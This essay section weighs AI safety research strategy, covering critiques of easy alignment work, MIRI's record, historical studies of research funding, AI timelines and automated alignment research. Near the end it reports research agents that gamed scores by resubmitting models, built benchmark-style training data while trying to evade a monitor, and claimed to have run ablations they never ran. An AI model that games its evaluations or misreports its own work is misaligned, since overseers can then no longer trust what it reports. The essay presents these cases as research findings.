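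Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objected to both the argument and its tone. He had helped to organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised as an exception, and he thinks mathematical work on alignment is neglected and perhaps crucial. But he considered blanket dismissals of other research silly. He thought research on debate was vitally important, and that frightening demonstrations probably influence policy much more than long conceptual essays do. He also feared that antagonising people would make it harder to win support for theory. One of his examples now looks weaker, because he called sparse autoencoders exciting about three months before Google DeepMind cut back its work on them. But he was right that critics should judge each of these lines of work separately.

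Wentworth could have recommended more theory without dismissing other work. One commenter thought research on current models was valuable, but that an additional researcher would do more good in theory because so few people work on it. DeepMind's team also considers where an additional researcher should go, but chooses practical tasks. People who agree that neglected work deserves more attention can still disagree about where to add a researcher, because they disagree about which work is relevant.

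### Whom Wentworth would recruit

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. Many newcomers arrived through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He thinks these clubs brought in fairly typical science and engineering students, most of whom did not know enough to see a way into the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a recent physics PhD, who know a lot of applied mathematics and can borrow tools from other subjects. He cares about the skills rather than the degree, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He would like these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the present field, so that their colleagues reward progress on hard problems.

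The hostile reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. A more favourable reviewer liked his account of flinching, but thought people with good research taste could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem. Another commenter thought the most important quality was a willingness to stay confused, perhaps for years, without publishable results. Funders would struggle to support such people, because outsiders can't tell productive confusion from a lack of progress.

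Physicists would also face the selection Wentworth describes. He expects them to survive it because they will make real progress on hard problems, but funders would still have to recognise that progress.

### When solving a visible problem brings danger closer

Wentworth thinks that easy work mostly wastes effort. Wei Dai thinks that successful work on the wrong problem can make a catastrophe more likely. Dai's argument, in which legible problems are the ones that company leaders and policymakers can understand, has five steps:

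1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while illegible problems remain.
3. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
4. This leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. If those problems could cause a catastrophe, work on legible problems has low or even negative value.

Suppose researchers need eight years to solve the legible problems and seven to solve the illegible ones. Leaders deploy the system once the legible problems are solved, and by then researchers have solved the illegible ones too. If extra funding gets the legible problems solved in five years, leaders deploy two years too early. But if somebody has persuaded them that the illegible problems are serious, they wait seven years. Dai therefore considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving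 it.

He counts a model's willingness to help terrorists build biological weapons as a highly legible problem. He was reluctant to name illegible ones because he thought most readers would dismiss them, but he later listed several in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research.

One commenter doubted the first step, noting that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that his argument could apply only to problems that actually delay deployment. With that limit, the argument survives the objection but covers fewer problems, because solving a problem that leaders ignore does not bring deployment forward.

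Dai also considers a reply, drawn from Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem before they can tackle an illegible one. Training current models with human feedback, for example, might teach people what they need to know to align much more capable systems. Dai would ask whether some even less legible problem would be safer to work on. Wentworth cited the same training as an example of a different danger, that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. This worries him more than the risk that such work makes leaders overconfident.

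Another commenter suggested that many researchers who work on current models already accept something like Dai's argument. According to the commenter, these researchers think executives and policymakers do not yet see the problems the research addresses, but will by the time the most dangerous systems are ready. The researchers therefore expect the answers to be available when leaders want them. Dai is less hopeful that leaders will ever notice the philosophical problems.

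Legibility is also different from measurability. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a number that anybody could compare, and it made a hidden problem easier for leaders to see. Dai's argument supports such work, but it counts against using the same kind of method just to improve a score that leaders are waiting for.

### What happened to MIRI's research

For years MIRI deliberately chose problems that it considered central and difficult, so its record is an obvious test of that approach. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents. In 2017 it began a second programme, which MIRI (2024) describes as more engineering-heavy. The researchers wanted to build AI on foundations other than gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks, hoping that such a system would be easier to align.

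This second programme was MIRI's largest focus for several years. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million across all its work in 2020. At the end of 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares announced that the project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might arrive, though some of their colleagues still wanted to rescue it.

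Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the theory was flawed or the subject was too hard. Another group might succeed with the same idea if MIRI carried it out badly, and other theories remain if this one was flawed. Only the subject being too hard would count much against choosing problems by their difficulty. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because MIRI kept most of the work private. One researcher whom MIRI had supported blamed it for being poorly run and paying too little attention to earlier research, but still thought any serious approach to alignment would need the broad goals of agent foundations.

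One failure is also weak evidence about long shots in general. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that each such programme has a 10% chance of success and that each has a 1% chance. After one failure, their probability for the 10% view falls only from 50% to 48%. Ten independent failures would reduce it to 28%. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update guessed that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, which would make their failures far from independent.

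MIRI kept working on agent foundations in 2020, but that programme has not solved the problem either. Soares wrote in 2022 that, at the pace of the previous decade, such work would take about a century to explain minds well enough to align them. Only three to six people were doing it, and he thought fifty might do better. In 2024 MIRI said the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and prioritised policy and public communication.

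In a discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraiser, an employee gave a more favourable personal assessment. The employee considered the agent foundations team a clear success at the time because its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. That may be true, since a good bet can lose, but an organisation that judges its bets this way needs evidence besides the outcome to show that it chose well.

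MIRI's change of priorities resembles Alice's. MIRI took on a hard problem, recognised that it was not getting far enough, and turned to governance. This fits Wentworth's account of how researchers end up leaving hard problems, and it also shows that choosing a problem for its difficulty is not enough to make progress on it. The record is weak evidence against working on hard problems, but stronger evidence against scaling up such work before outsiders can check any intermediate results, because MIRI reported steady progress only a year before it gave up on the programme.

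### How to recognise a sensible order of work

Starting with an easier version of a problem makes sense if the solution helps with the harder version. To find out whether it does, researchers have to put the difficulty back and see whether the earlier work helps. Good results on the easy version can't show this, and neither can the number of people working on easy problems, because a well-run field might also start with them.

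Carol could first develop methods for detecting a fault when all the sensors are accurate. She could then let a model tamper with some of the sensors, while keeping a separate record of what really happened, and compare her methods with ones that somebody else develops from scratch with the same effort. If hers do better, the easy version was a useful step. If they do no better, and the same thing happens when researchers add back other difficulties that were left out, the field has probably been streetlighting.

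| | Sensible order | Misdirected effort |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers restore a difficulty | Earlier methods give them a head start | They have to begin again |
| Researchers finish an easy problem | They move to a harder version | They find another easy problem |
| Other people work on the hard problem directly | They use the earlier results | They find nothing they can use |

Carol should say in advance which difficulty she has left out and when she will put it back. Her colleagues could then check whether she did so, without having to guess whether she had left it out because it was hard.

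Soares would trust a failure in this test more than a success. He expects researchers to get little more warning before the sharp left turn than they already have. He does not count current models' good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view, because he never predicted that they would answer badly. A method might likewise survive every difficulty that researchers can create today and still fail on one that appears only in a more capable system.

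The test also requires some people to be working on the hard version already, because otherwise nobody will find out whether the easier results help them.

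## Can the uses of research be foreseen?

Claiming that work on an easy problem will later help with a hard one requires predicting how its results will be used. Richard Ngo doubts that people can do this for the most important discoveries. He and David Bau cite Newton, Darwin and Galileo, while Leopold Aschenbrenner cites the steady gains of deep learning. Famous cases can support either view because writers choose their own examples. Since the 1960s, several groups have looked for better evidence by tracing the origins of a whole set of advances, or by following thousands of research grants to see who used the results.

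### Why two studies of the 1960s disagreed

The US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963. In 1965 it set up Project Hindsight to find out how much this research had improved its weapons and what kind of management had made it useful. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 recent systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft and a howitzer, and where possible compared them with older equipment that did a similar job. When a team found new science or technology in a system, it asked the engineers where they had got the idea, then interviewed that source, and so on back to the originator.

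The teams counted *events*, each a new idea and the work that first tested it. *Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes 710 events and classes 91% as technology and 9% as science. According to a summary by Chalmers Sherwin, who had overseen the project, a recognised defence need motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, which is research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

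The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research at American universities, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in electronics), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid). About 70% of the events its researchers traced were "non-mission" research, done with no particular application in view.

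| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Starting point | 20 weapons and other military systems | Five innovations, mostly civilian |
| How far back | Mainly to 1945, or 1935 for some science | Considerably further |
| What counted as an event | Anything new since the previous weapon | Key steps in the innovation's whole history |
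| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

The researchers looked back over different lengths of time, which could explain much of their disagreement. Suppose an innovation depends on 100 events. Forty happened in the last 20 years, and two of those came from undirected research. Of the 60 older events, 54 came from undirected research. Someone who looks back 20 years will report that undirected research contributed 5% of the events, while someone who traces all 100 will report 56%.

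Hindsight's findings suggest that its cut-off date excluded a good deal of science. Fewer than 16% of the technological events drew on science discovered after 1935. The rest came from nineteenth-century theory, trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation. The engineers used Newton's laws and Ohm's law constantly, but they had learned them at university or looked them up in a handbook, so nobody counted them as events. Sherwin wrote that the results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

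The results also depended on the definition of an event. Sherwin and Isenson, in their 1967 article on Hindsight, say that better weapons came mostly from combining many innovations, only 10% of which existed when engineers designed the earlier weapon. Each innovation counted as one event, so the transistor counted for no more than a technique for welding aluminium. This gives a large total for engineering, which advances in many small steps. The final report defends the method by pointing out that a transistor would be little use in a missile's computer if the other components were still large and leaky, but this doesn't show that the other components were equally hard to invent.

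Both sponsors also had an interest in the answer. The Defense Department had paid for roughly 60% of the relevant research but had directly funded 85% of the events, and it used the results to argue for keeping its research budget. The NSF needed evidence that basic research has practical benefits. These interests could matter even if both studies were honest, because a reasonable choice of starting date could largely determine the result before anyone counted an event. Hindsight's leaders acknowledged this limit, warning readers not to draw conclusions about the value of science as a whole. They said it was hard to imagine radio without the work of Maxwell and Hertz.

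### What Hindsight's planners failed to foresee

The details of Project Hindsight show how little the planners could predict, although people usually cite it in favour of planning. Over 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon system. The investigators worked backwards from finished weapons because they knew that people who produce new knowledge, particularly basic knowledge, are often unaware of many of its eventual uses.

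Engineers also misjudged which discoveries they would need, even when they had a specific goal and a known method of working. In at least three cases, including the LANCE missile, the department began development after being assured that the science and technology it needed already existed. But about 41% of LANCE's events happened after development had started. The designers had extrapolated from their experience, which was less reliable for more advanced weapons.

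Four areas of science were especially useful: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor technology. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew the design engineers' problems in detail. The final report concludes that having a specific application in mind was not enough to predict whether anybody would use the results. It was probably more important that scientists knew who needed the knowledge, and that engineers knew which scientists were working on the problem.

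The investigators also looked at a sample of important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts. In each case, experts had disagreed about the approach's merit, and the researcher who eventually succeeded had left the group and found money elsewhere. The final report recommends that every field have several sources of funding. That advice makes sense whether or not anyone can foresee uses, because it protects good ideas from a single funder's mistake.

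### Basic research with a purpose

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a study of the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years. *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (Speaking of Research, 2010) reports that Comroe and Dripps examined 4,000 articles with the help of consultants and judged 2,500 of them essential to the advances. They classed 62% of the key articles as basic research. The scientists behind 41% of the key articles had not been doing clinically oriented work.

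Supporters of basic research often quote these figures, but the gap between them is more informative than either figure alone. If 62% of the articles were basic and only 41% had no clinical orientation, then at least 21% were both basic and clinically oriented. In those studies, the researchers wanted to know how something in the body works and had patients in mind.

People debating interpretability often confuse doing basic research with ignoring what the research is for. Leo Gao's programme, for example, is basic research with a theory of impact, so evidence that basic research is valuable is not evidence that researchers should ignore the purpose of their work.

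The figures also depend on the judgement of two people, Comroe and Dripps, about which articles were essential. They already knew what the research had led to, so they could easily see an old article as a step toward the result. A funder in 1940 would have seen the same article among hundreds of others that seemed just as promising.

### Starting from the grants instead of the successes

Hindsight, TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps all worked backward from successes, so they don't measure how often each kind of research fails. Suppose funders pay for 1,000 curiosity-led projects and 200 directed ones, and ten breakthroughs follow, seven of them from the curiosity-led projects. Tracing the breakthroughs would show that 70% of them came from curiosity-led projects. But 1.5% of the directed projects succeeded, compared with 0.7% of the curiosity-led ones, so the next grant would probably do more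 good on a directed project.

Hindsight's final report makes roughly this mistake about budgets. It suggests, as one possible conclusion, that a department interested only in better weapons should spend about a tenth as much on science as on weapons technology. That figure is based on the number and cost of events that ended up in a weapon, and leaves out the cost of all the work that didn't.

Li, Azoulay and Sampat, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), avoided this problem by starting from the research. They took nearly all the grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007, 365,380 in total, and checked whether any private company's patent later cited an article from each grant. Their sample therefore includes grants with no such citation.

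| Kind of grant | Share later cited by a private patent |
|---|---|
| All grants | 31% |
| Summary names a disease | 35% |
| Summary names no disease | 30% |

Grants aimed at a disease did only slightly better than grants that named none. When Li and colleagues counted only patents on approved drugs, the two groups produced similar numbers, though research that named no disease seemed to take longer. Grants that answered an NIH request for work on a particular problem led to about as many patents as ones that scientists had proposed themselves, and to slightly more patents on approved drugs. Even research on simple organisms did almost as well as research on more complex ones.

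A funder would therefore have learned little about a grant's chance of being useful from whether it named a disease. But all the scientists in the study had applied to a health agency, and reviewers had already rejected many of their competitors, so the study does not compare planning with pure curiosity. A biologist who studies how cells divide may not mention cancer in her summary, but she and her reviewers know that her work could be relevant to it.

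Patent citations are also an imperfect measure. Companies sometimes cite an article for legal reasons, without learning anything from it. Li and colleagues counted only direct citations, so they missed research that influenced a patent through later articles, which probably happens more often with basic work. They also counted a grant that contributed to one minor patent as much as one that transformed a field. If curiosity-led research mostly fails but occasionally produces a huge advance, this method would not show it.

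Only 8.4% of the grants led to a patent by the scientists or their institutions, while 31% produced articles that a company's patent cited. Most of the uses came from other people, which matters for AI safety. In medicine, scientists don't have to foresee what their discoveries are good for, because a large industry searches the literature for anything it can sell.

### Does freedom produce better research?

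In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway. When he applied for a renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with this story. The reviewers thought there was almost no chance that the new DNA would reach its matching place in the cell. In the formula for scaling a bet, they misjudged technical success, but nothing in the story suggests that they misjudged relevance. It is therefore a good story about funding, but it does not show that the uses of research are unforeseeable.

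Azoulay and colleagues studied whether different funding rules would encourage more risky research like Capecchi's. An ordinary NIH grant usually lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large non-profit, chose scientists instead of projects. It typically supported them for five years and renewed them at least once, and its first review was lenient. If it dropped someone, it kept paying for two more years.

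Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended mainly on ordinary grants. HHMI had not chosen its scientists at random, so the researchers gave more weight to prizewinners who had resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointments.

HHMI scientists published 39% more articles than the comparison group of prizewinners and 96% more articles in the most cited 1% for their year, so each of their articles was about 40% more likely to reach that top 1%. They also moved into newer topics after their appointment. When they applied for NIH grants, reviewers gave them worse scores than the prizewinners, which suggests that project reviewers did not recognise what made these scientists successful.

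Azoulay and colleagues also report that HHMI scientists had 35% more flops, meaning articles that did worse than anything the scientist had published before. They take this as a sign that the scientists took more risks. But the scientists also published 39% more articles in total, so the share that flopped hardly changed. Their shift to newer topics is better evidence of risk-taking.

Several things besides freedom could explain the results. HHMI gave its scientists generous budgets, and its prestige may have brought them citations and better students. The weighting can only correct for differences that the researchers could measure. Citations show that other scientists noticed the work, but they don't show that anyone benefited from it.

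Even if freedom was the cause, HHMI gave it to a very unusual group. Its judges looked for scientists who had already published an important discovery without their former supervisors. This is a sensible way to judge research taste, and it fits Google DeepMind's view that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic has earned more room to explore. But it is little help in deciding what to do with newcomers who have no record, and AI safety has many of them.

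### Useful, but when?

A discovery can be useful but arrive too late for the problem it was funded to solve. In Hindsight, directed basic research took about nine years to go from idea to weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Li and colleagues followed grants for up to 25 years, and the share cited by patents was still rising long after the funding ended. DeepMind's team wants its work to matter within about ten years. On Hindsight's figures, directed basic research would barely meet that deadline, and much undirected research would miss it. AI researchers can test an idea on a new model within weeks, so their delays may be shorter, but nobody has measured them in the same way.

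Most of the research in these studies had no fixed deadline, but wartime research did. Vannevar Bush directed much of it for the US government, and an article from the Manhattan Institute recounts that his agency supported radar, early computers and the Manhattan Project. Bush thought these directed projects had succeeded so quickly only because scientists had already built up a large stock of knowledge. Both sides can use this lesson, because it implies that people in a hurry should rely on earlier discoveries and that earlier researchers needed time to make them.

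### How specific should a theory of impact be?

People have often failed to foresee the particular uses of a discovery, and even engineers with a definite goal could not list what they would have to find out. But researchers knew what problem they were trying to solve in nearly all of Hindsight's recent events and in more than half of Comroe and Dripps's key articles. The record therefore does not establish that breakthroughs cannot be planned. TRACES is the strongest evidence that they cannot, but it covers only five innovations.

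Successful researchers in other fields usually could not have explained in detail, at the start, how their work would lead to its eventual use. If a funder demanded a detailed chain of steps from an early AI safety project to lower risk, many applicants would invent the later steps. For a small grant, it should be enough to name an important problem and explain why understanding some part of it better would help.

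A large commitment needs more detail, which should be about the next user rather than the final use. Researchers can say who would use the result, what that person cannot do now, and whether anyone has tried it. The most productive programmes in the Hindsight study had goals of roughly this kind. In the Air Force's NAVAHO missile programme, for example, researchers had definite and very ambitious targets for range and guidance but could explore several ways of meeting them, and much of what they learned went into other weapons. DeepMind's North Stars are about as specific as those targets.

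The historical studies treat every use of research as a success. A patent counts whichever disease it concerns, and so does an idea that improves a different missile from the intended one. In AI, an unexpected use may be to build a more capable system, which was one of Segerie's worries about interpretability. AI safety researchers should therefore say more than a biologist would about how their work might be used. If they cannot predict its uses, they should at least explain why it would help people working on safety more than people working on capabilities.

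## How much time is left, and what can be automated?

In Project Hindsight, directed basic research took about nine years to be used in a weapon. Whether a similar delay would be too long for AI safety research depends on how soon *transformative AI* arrives, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is unsure of the date, but thinks AGI could plausibly be two to five years away. It particularly values work that would produce results by then, because it considers an early arrival the most important scenario to influence. Today's models are also better stand-ins for dangerous systems if those systems arrive soon.

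Another reason the team wants quick results is that it believes long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers with feedback get further for the same effort. It would therefore want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

The deadline is a reason to choose projects that finish soon, but the value of feedback makes it worth dividing even long projects into steps that somebody can check. Suppose each ten-year programme has a 20% chance of being on the right track, and a test after one year reliably shows which ones are. Researchers then spend one year on every programme and nine more on the fifth that pass, an average of 2.8 years instead of ten. They can try more than three times as many programmes on the same budget, and this gain doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Leo Gao can accept the argument for feedback, since he says ambitious interpretability already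 has good feedback, but the argument from the deadline is harder for him to answer.

### What a deadline costs a long project

Suppose that, until transformative AI arrives, its chance of arriving is the same every year. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives within *m* years, the chance that a project lasting *t* years finishes first is

**P(finishes in time) = 2^(−*t*/*m*)**

| Median arrival | Two-year project | Ten-year project | Value the long project needs, compared with the short one |
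|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.76 | 0.25 | about 3 times |
| 20 years | 0.93 | 0.71 | about 1.3 times |

A threefold difference is large between two similar projects, but small compared with the disagreement about how valuable full understanding would be. Someone who shares Gao's hopes could still choose the ten-year project even if their median estimate of the time left is five years. Gao's uncertainty about technical success may matter more than how much time is left.

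People who are unsure of the median should average the probabilities of finishing in time under each estimate. If they give equal weight to medians of five and 20 years, the long project has to be about 1.8 times as valuable as the short one to be worth choosing. About three quarters of the long project's chance of finishing in time comes from the 20-year case, so even a moderate chance of a late arrival greatly strengthens the case for long projects.

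Early results help too. If a ten-year project delivers half its value after three years, the multiple needed with a five-year median falls from 3 to about 1.7. But developers need time to adopt a finished method. The table also assumes a constant yearly chance of transformative AI for simplicity. Someone who thinks it is almost impossible within two years but very likely within eight should favour short projects more strongly than the table suggests.

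Forecasts vary widely, and many are about how fast AI research will go rather than when transformative AI will arrive. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026), a January forum post, cites work by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts gave a 20% chance that AI would triple the pace of AI research and development by 2029, while forecasters with strong records gave an 8% chance. It also cites the AI Futures Project's prediction of a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress in December 2031, and OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

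### AI researchers at work on ten alignment failures

AI systems that bring the deadline closer could also do some of the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and submitted it for scoring. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours, looking at what the others had tried before each new attempt.

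Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how far training had moved the model toward a perfect score:

**Share of gap closed = (trained score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)**

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. Shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.075 give 0.3, while their ordinary average is 0.425. A method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easy ones. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

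For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all simulated conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke it. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so much of the success depended on how people had designed the score.

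For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and all had written a paper on at least one of the problems. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

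Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. People submitted about four ideas per problem and could not revise them after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of the lead is luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, which somebody might have fixed on a second attempt. The difference in cost is better evidence. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processor, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

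The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' survey of earlier research, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each condition only once.

The paper lists other limits. Benchmarks only approximate a model's behaviour in real use, and the gains might not survive extensive further training. The methods could have harmed abilities that nobody measured. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas. The agents have nothing to improve if nobody has written a benchmark for a failure, and they can't try hundreds of ideas if a failure appears only after days of work.

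### Why automation favours problems with scores

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *crisp* tasks from *fuzzy* ones. Experts can agree on whether a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has been completed. They may disagree about a fuzzy one, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, are still easy to judge, but people make systematic errors in judging others.

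Safety researchers have to judge what they can infer from a proxy about a system they cannot safely test, a fuzzy task that people often get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute class choosing between research directions as the same kind of task. So even if agents ran all of a laboratory's experiments, they might not settle which line of research it should scale up.

For now, a laboratory with cheap AI labour will get the most from projects that can be scored automatically. This favours DeepMind's proxy tasks over theoretical work. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026), a forum post from May, gives what it calls a "pretty rough and hand-wavy" ranking of ten fields by the quality of their feedback and companies' incentive to automate them. Scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot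 easily check, comes first and interpretability second. Theoretical alignment and agent foundations come last.

The May post gives interpretability five out of five for feedback, whereas the January post gives it only 3.88 out of ten. The May score mainly reflects methods such as steering, where an agent can change the activations and look at the model's output. The post predicts that new methods will need human insight. A single score for "interpretability" hides the distinction that matters most here, between work an agent can test by itself and work that needs human insight.

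Cheap labour also makes Goodhart's law a bigger problem, because more attempts bring more chances to exploit flaws in a measure. When a measure tracks the goal poorly, finding a better one can be worth more than having agents make 100 times as many attempts.

Some of Chen and colleagues' agents cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. The researchers didn't report any of these methods, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

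Bowkis and colleagues worry more about honest errors. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are ones reviewers miss. Agents that share weights will also tend to make the same mistakes. For example, suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong about a model's safety. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is, the chance is at least one in ten.

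Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is somewhat reassured that people automating other sciences will meet many of the same problems. Their solutions may well help. But in most sciences, researchers can find an error by building on the result and seeing what fails. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

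### Could AI labour make full understanding affordable?

The prospect of automation can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that researchers should do more to prepare for complete reverse-engineering, because AI labour might later build on work done now. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that an approach that seems very limited today should still count as promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

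Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a full explanation would be 100 million words long. At 1,000 words a day, one person would need about 400 working years to write it, while a thousand AI agents working at that pace would need 100 days. A person would still need more than three working years to read the result, without checking any of it.

Producing explanations cheaply therefore helps only if researchers can also check them automatically. They might eventually do this with Gao's measures of features and circuits, or with ARC's test of whether an explanation predicts a network's accuracy. The most valuable preparation would be to improve such tests and build small networks to try them on. Explaining more circuits by hand could become less valuable, except where it teaches researchers what a good test should measure, because agents may soon do the same work for much less money.

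*Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) describes one possible test. One agent studies a network and writes a description of it, without knowing how the description will be used. A second agent then answers questions about the network's behaviour, such as which new training example would improve it most, once with the description and once without. The first agent earns a reward if its description makes the answers more accurate or saves computation. Because it doesn't know the questions in advance, a trick that helps with only one kind of question earns little.

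The post's author was 66% confident that agents would become able to do open-ended interpretability research at some point between 2027 and 2030. But the author estimated only a 5% chance that the resulting methods would fully translate a network into something people can understand, and a 35% chance that they would produce a partial description capturing much of its behaviour. Even the partial description might fail to reveal a model scheming toward a distant goal if the questions used in training covered only short tasks.

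*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) has a narrower aim. In Barez's example, a doctor questions an AI system's diagnosis, and an agent looks inside the model and explains in medical terms what led to the diagnosis. If the doctor finds a mistake, the agent locates its cause, compares several ways of editing the model, makes a permanent change and checks for side effects. Barez would measure explanations by whether they help experts catch errors. The agenda contains proposed experiments but no results yet, and Barez does not claim that agents will make complete reverse-engineering practical.

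One of its examples accidentally shows the danger of using an expert's verdict as the score. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model diagnoses a lung infection, and the agenda treats jet lag as the more reasonable explanation. But jet lag does not cause shortness of breath, while a blood clot in the lung can cause both symptoms and is a known risk after long flights. A permanent edit in favour of jet lag could make the model miss such clots in later patients.

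Google DeepMind's team also wants people to invest in automation now, so that interpretability can keep up if AI progress accelerates. It is particularly interested in agents that use interpretability tools and in models trained to describe activations in words. These would be useful whether or not anyone ever understands a whole network.

The evidence so far supports using AI labour on problems that have a good measure of progress. Chen and colleagues' agents improved the scores on all ten of their problems, while the case that full understanding will become practical still rests on forecasts and proposals. A commenter on the May ranking thought comprehensive reverse-engineering might be easier to automate than other important parts of alignment, but doubted that language models could yet make new advances in it. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research organisation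 FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not. The speaker argues that automation will not advance interpretability until researchers automate some of the evaluation, and that they do not yet have the tools to check the agents that would do it.

Better evidence could come from ARC's 432-parameter network, which people have failed to explain fully. If agents could pass ARC's test on it, and then on larger networks of other kinds, the case for preparing to reverse-engineer language models would be much stronger.

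### Which research speeds up first?

Agents may eventually be able to do a ten-year project, but they may also speed up the development of transformative AI. Suppose the median arrival is five years away at today's pace, AI begins to accelerate research after four years, and the yearly chance of arrival rises in proportion to the speed of capabilities research.

| Safety research after year 4 | Capabilities research after year 4 | Chance that the ten-year project finishes in time |
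|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | Today's speed | 0.25 |
| 10 times as fast | Today's speed | 0.53 |
| 10 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 0.25 |
| 5 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 0.11 |

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, a long safety project is no more likely to finish in time than before. Cheap AI labour improves the project's chances only if it speeds up safety work more than capabilities research, or speeds up safety work earlier.

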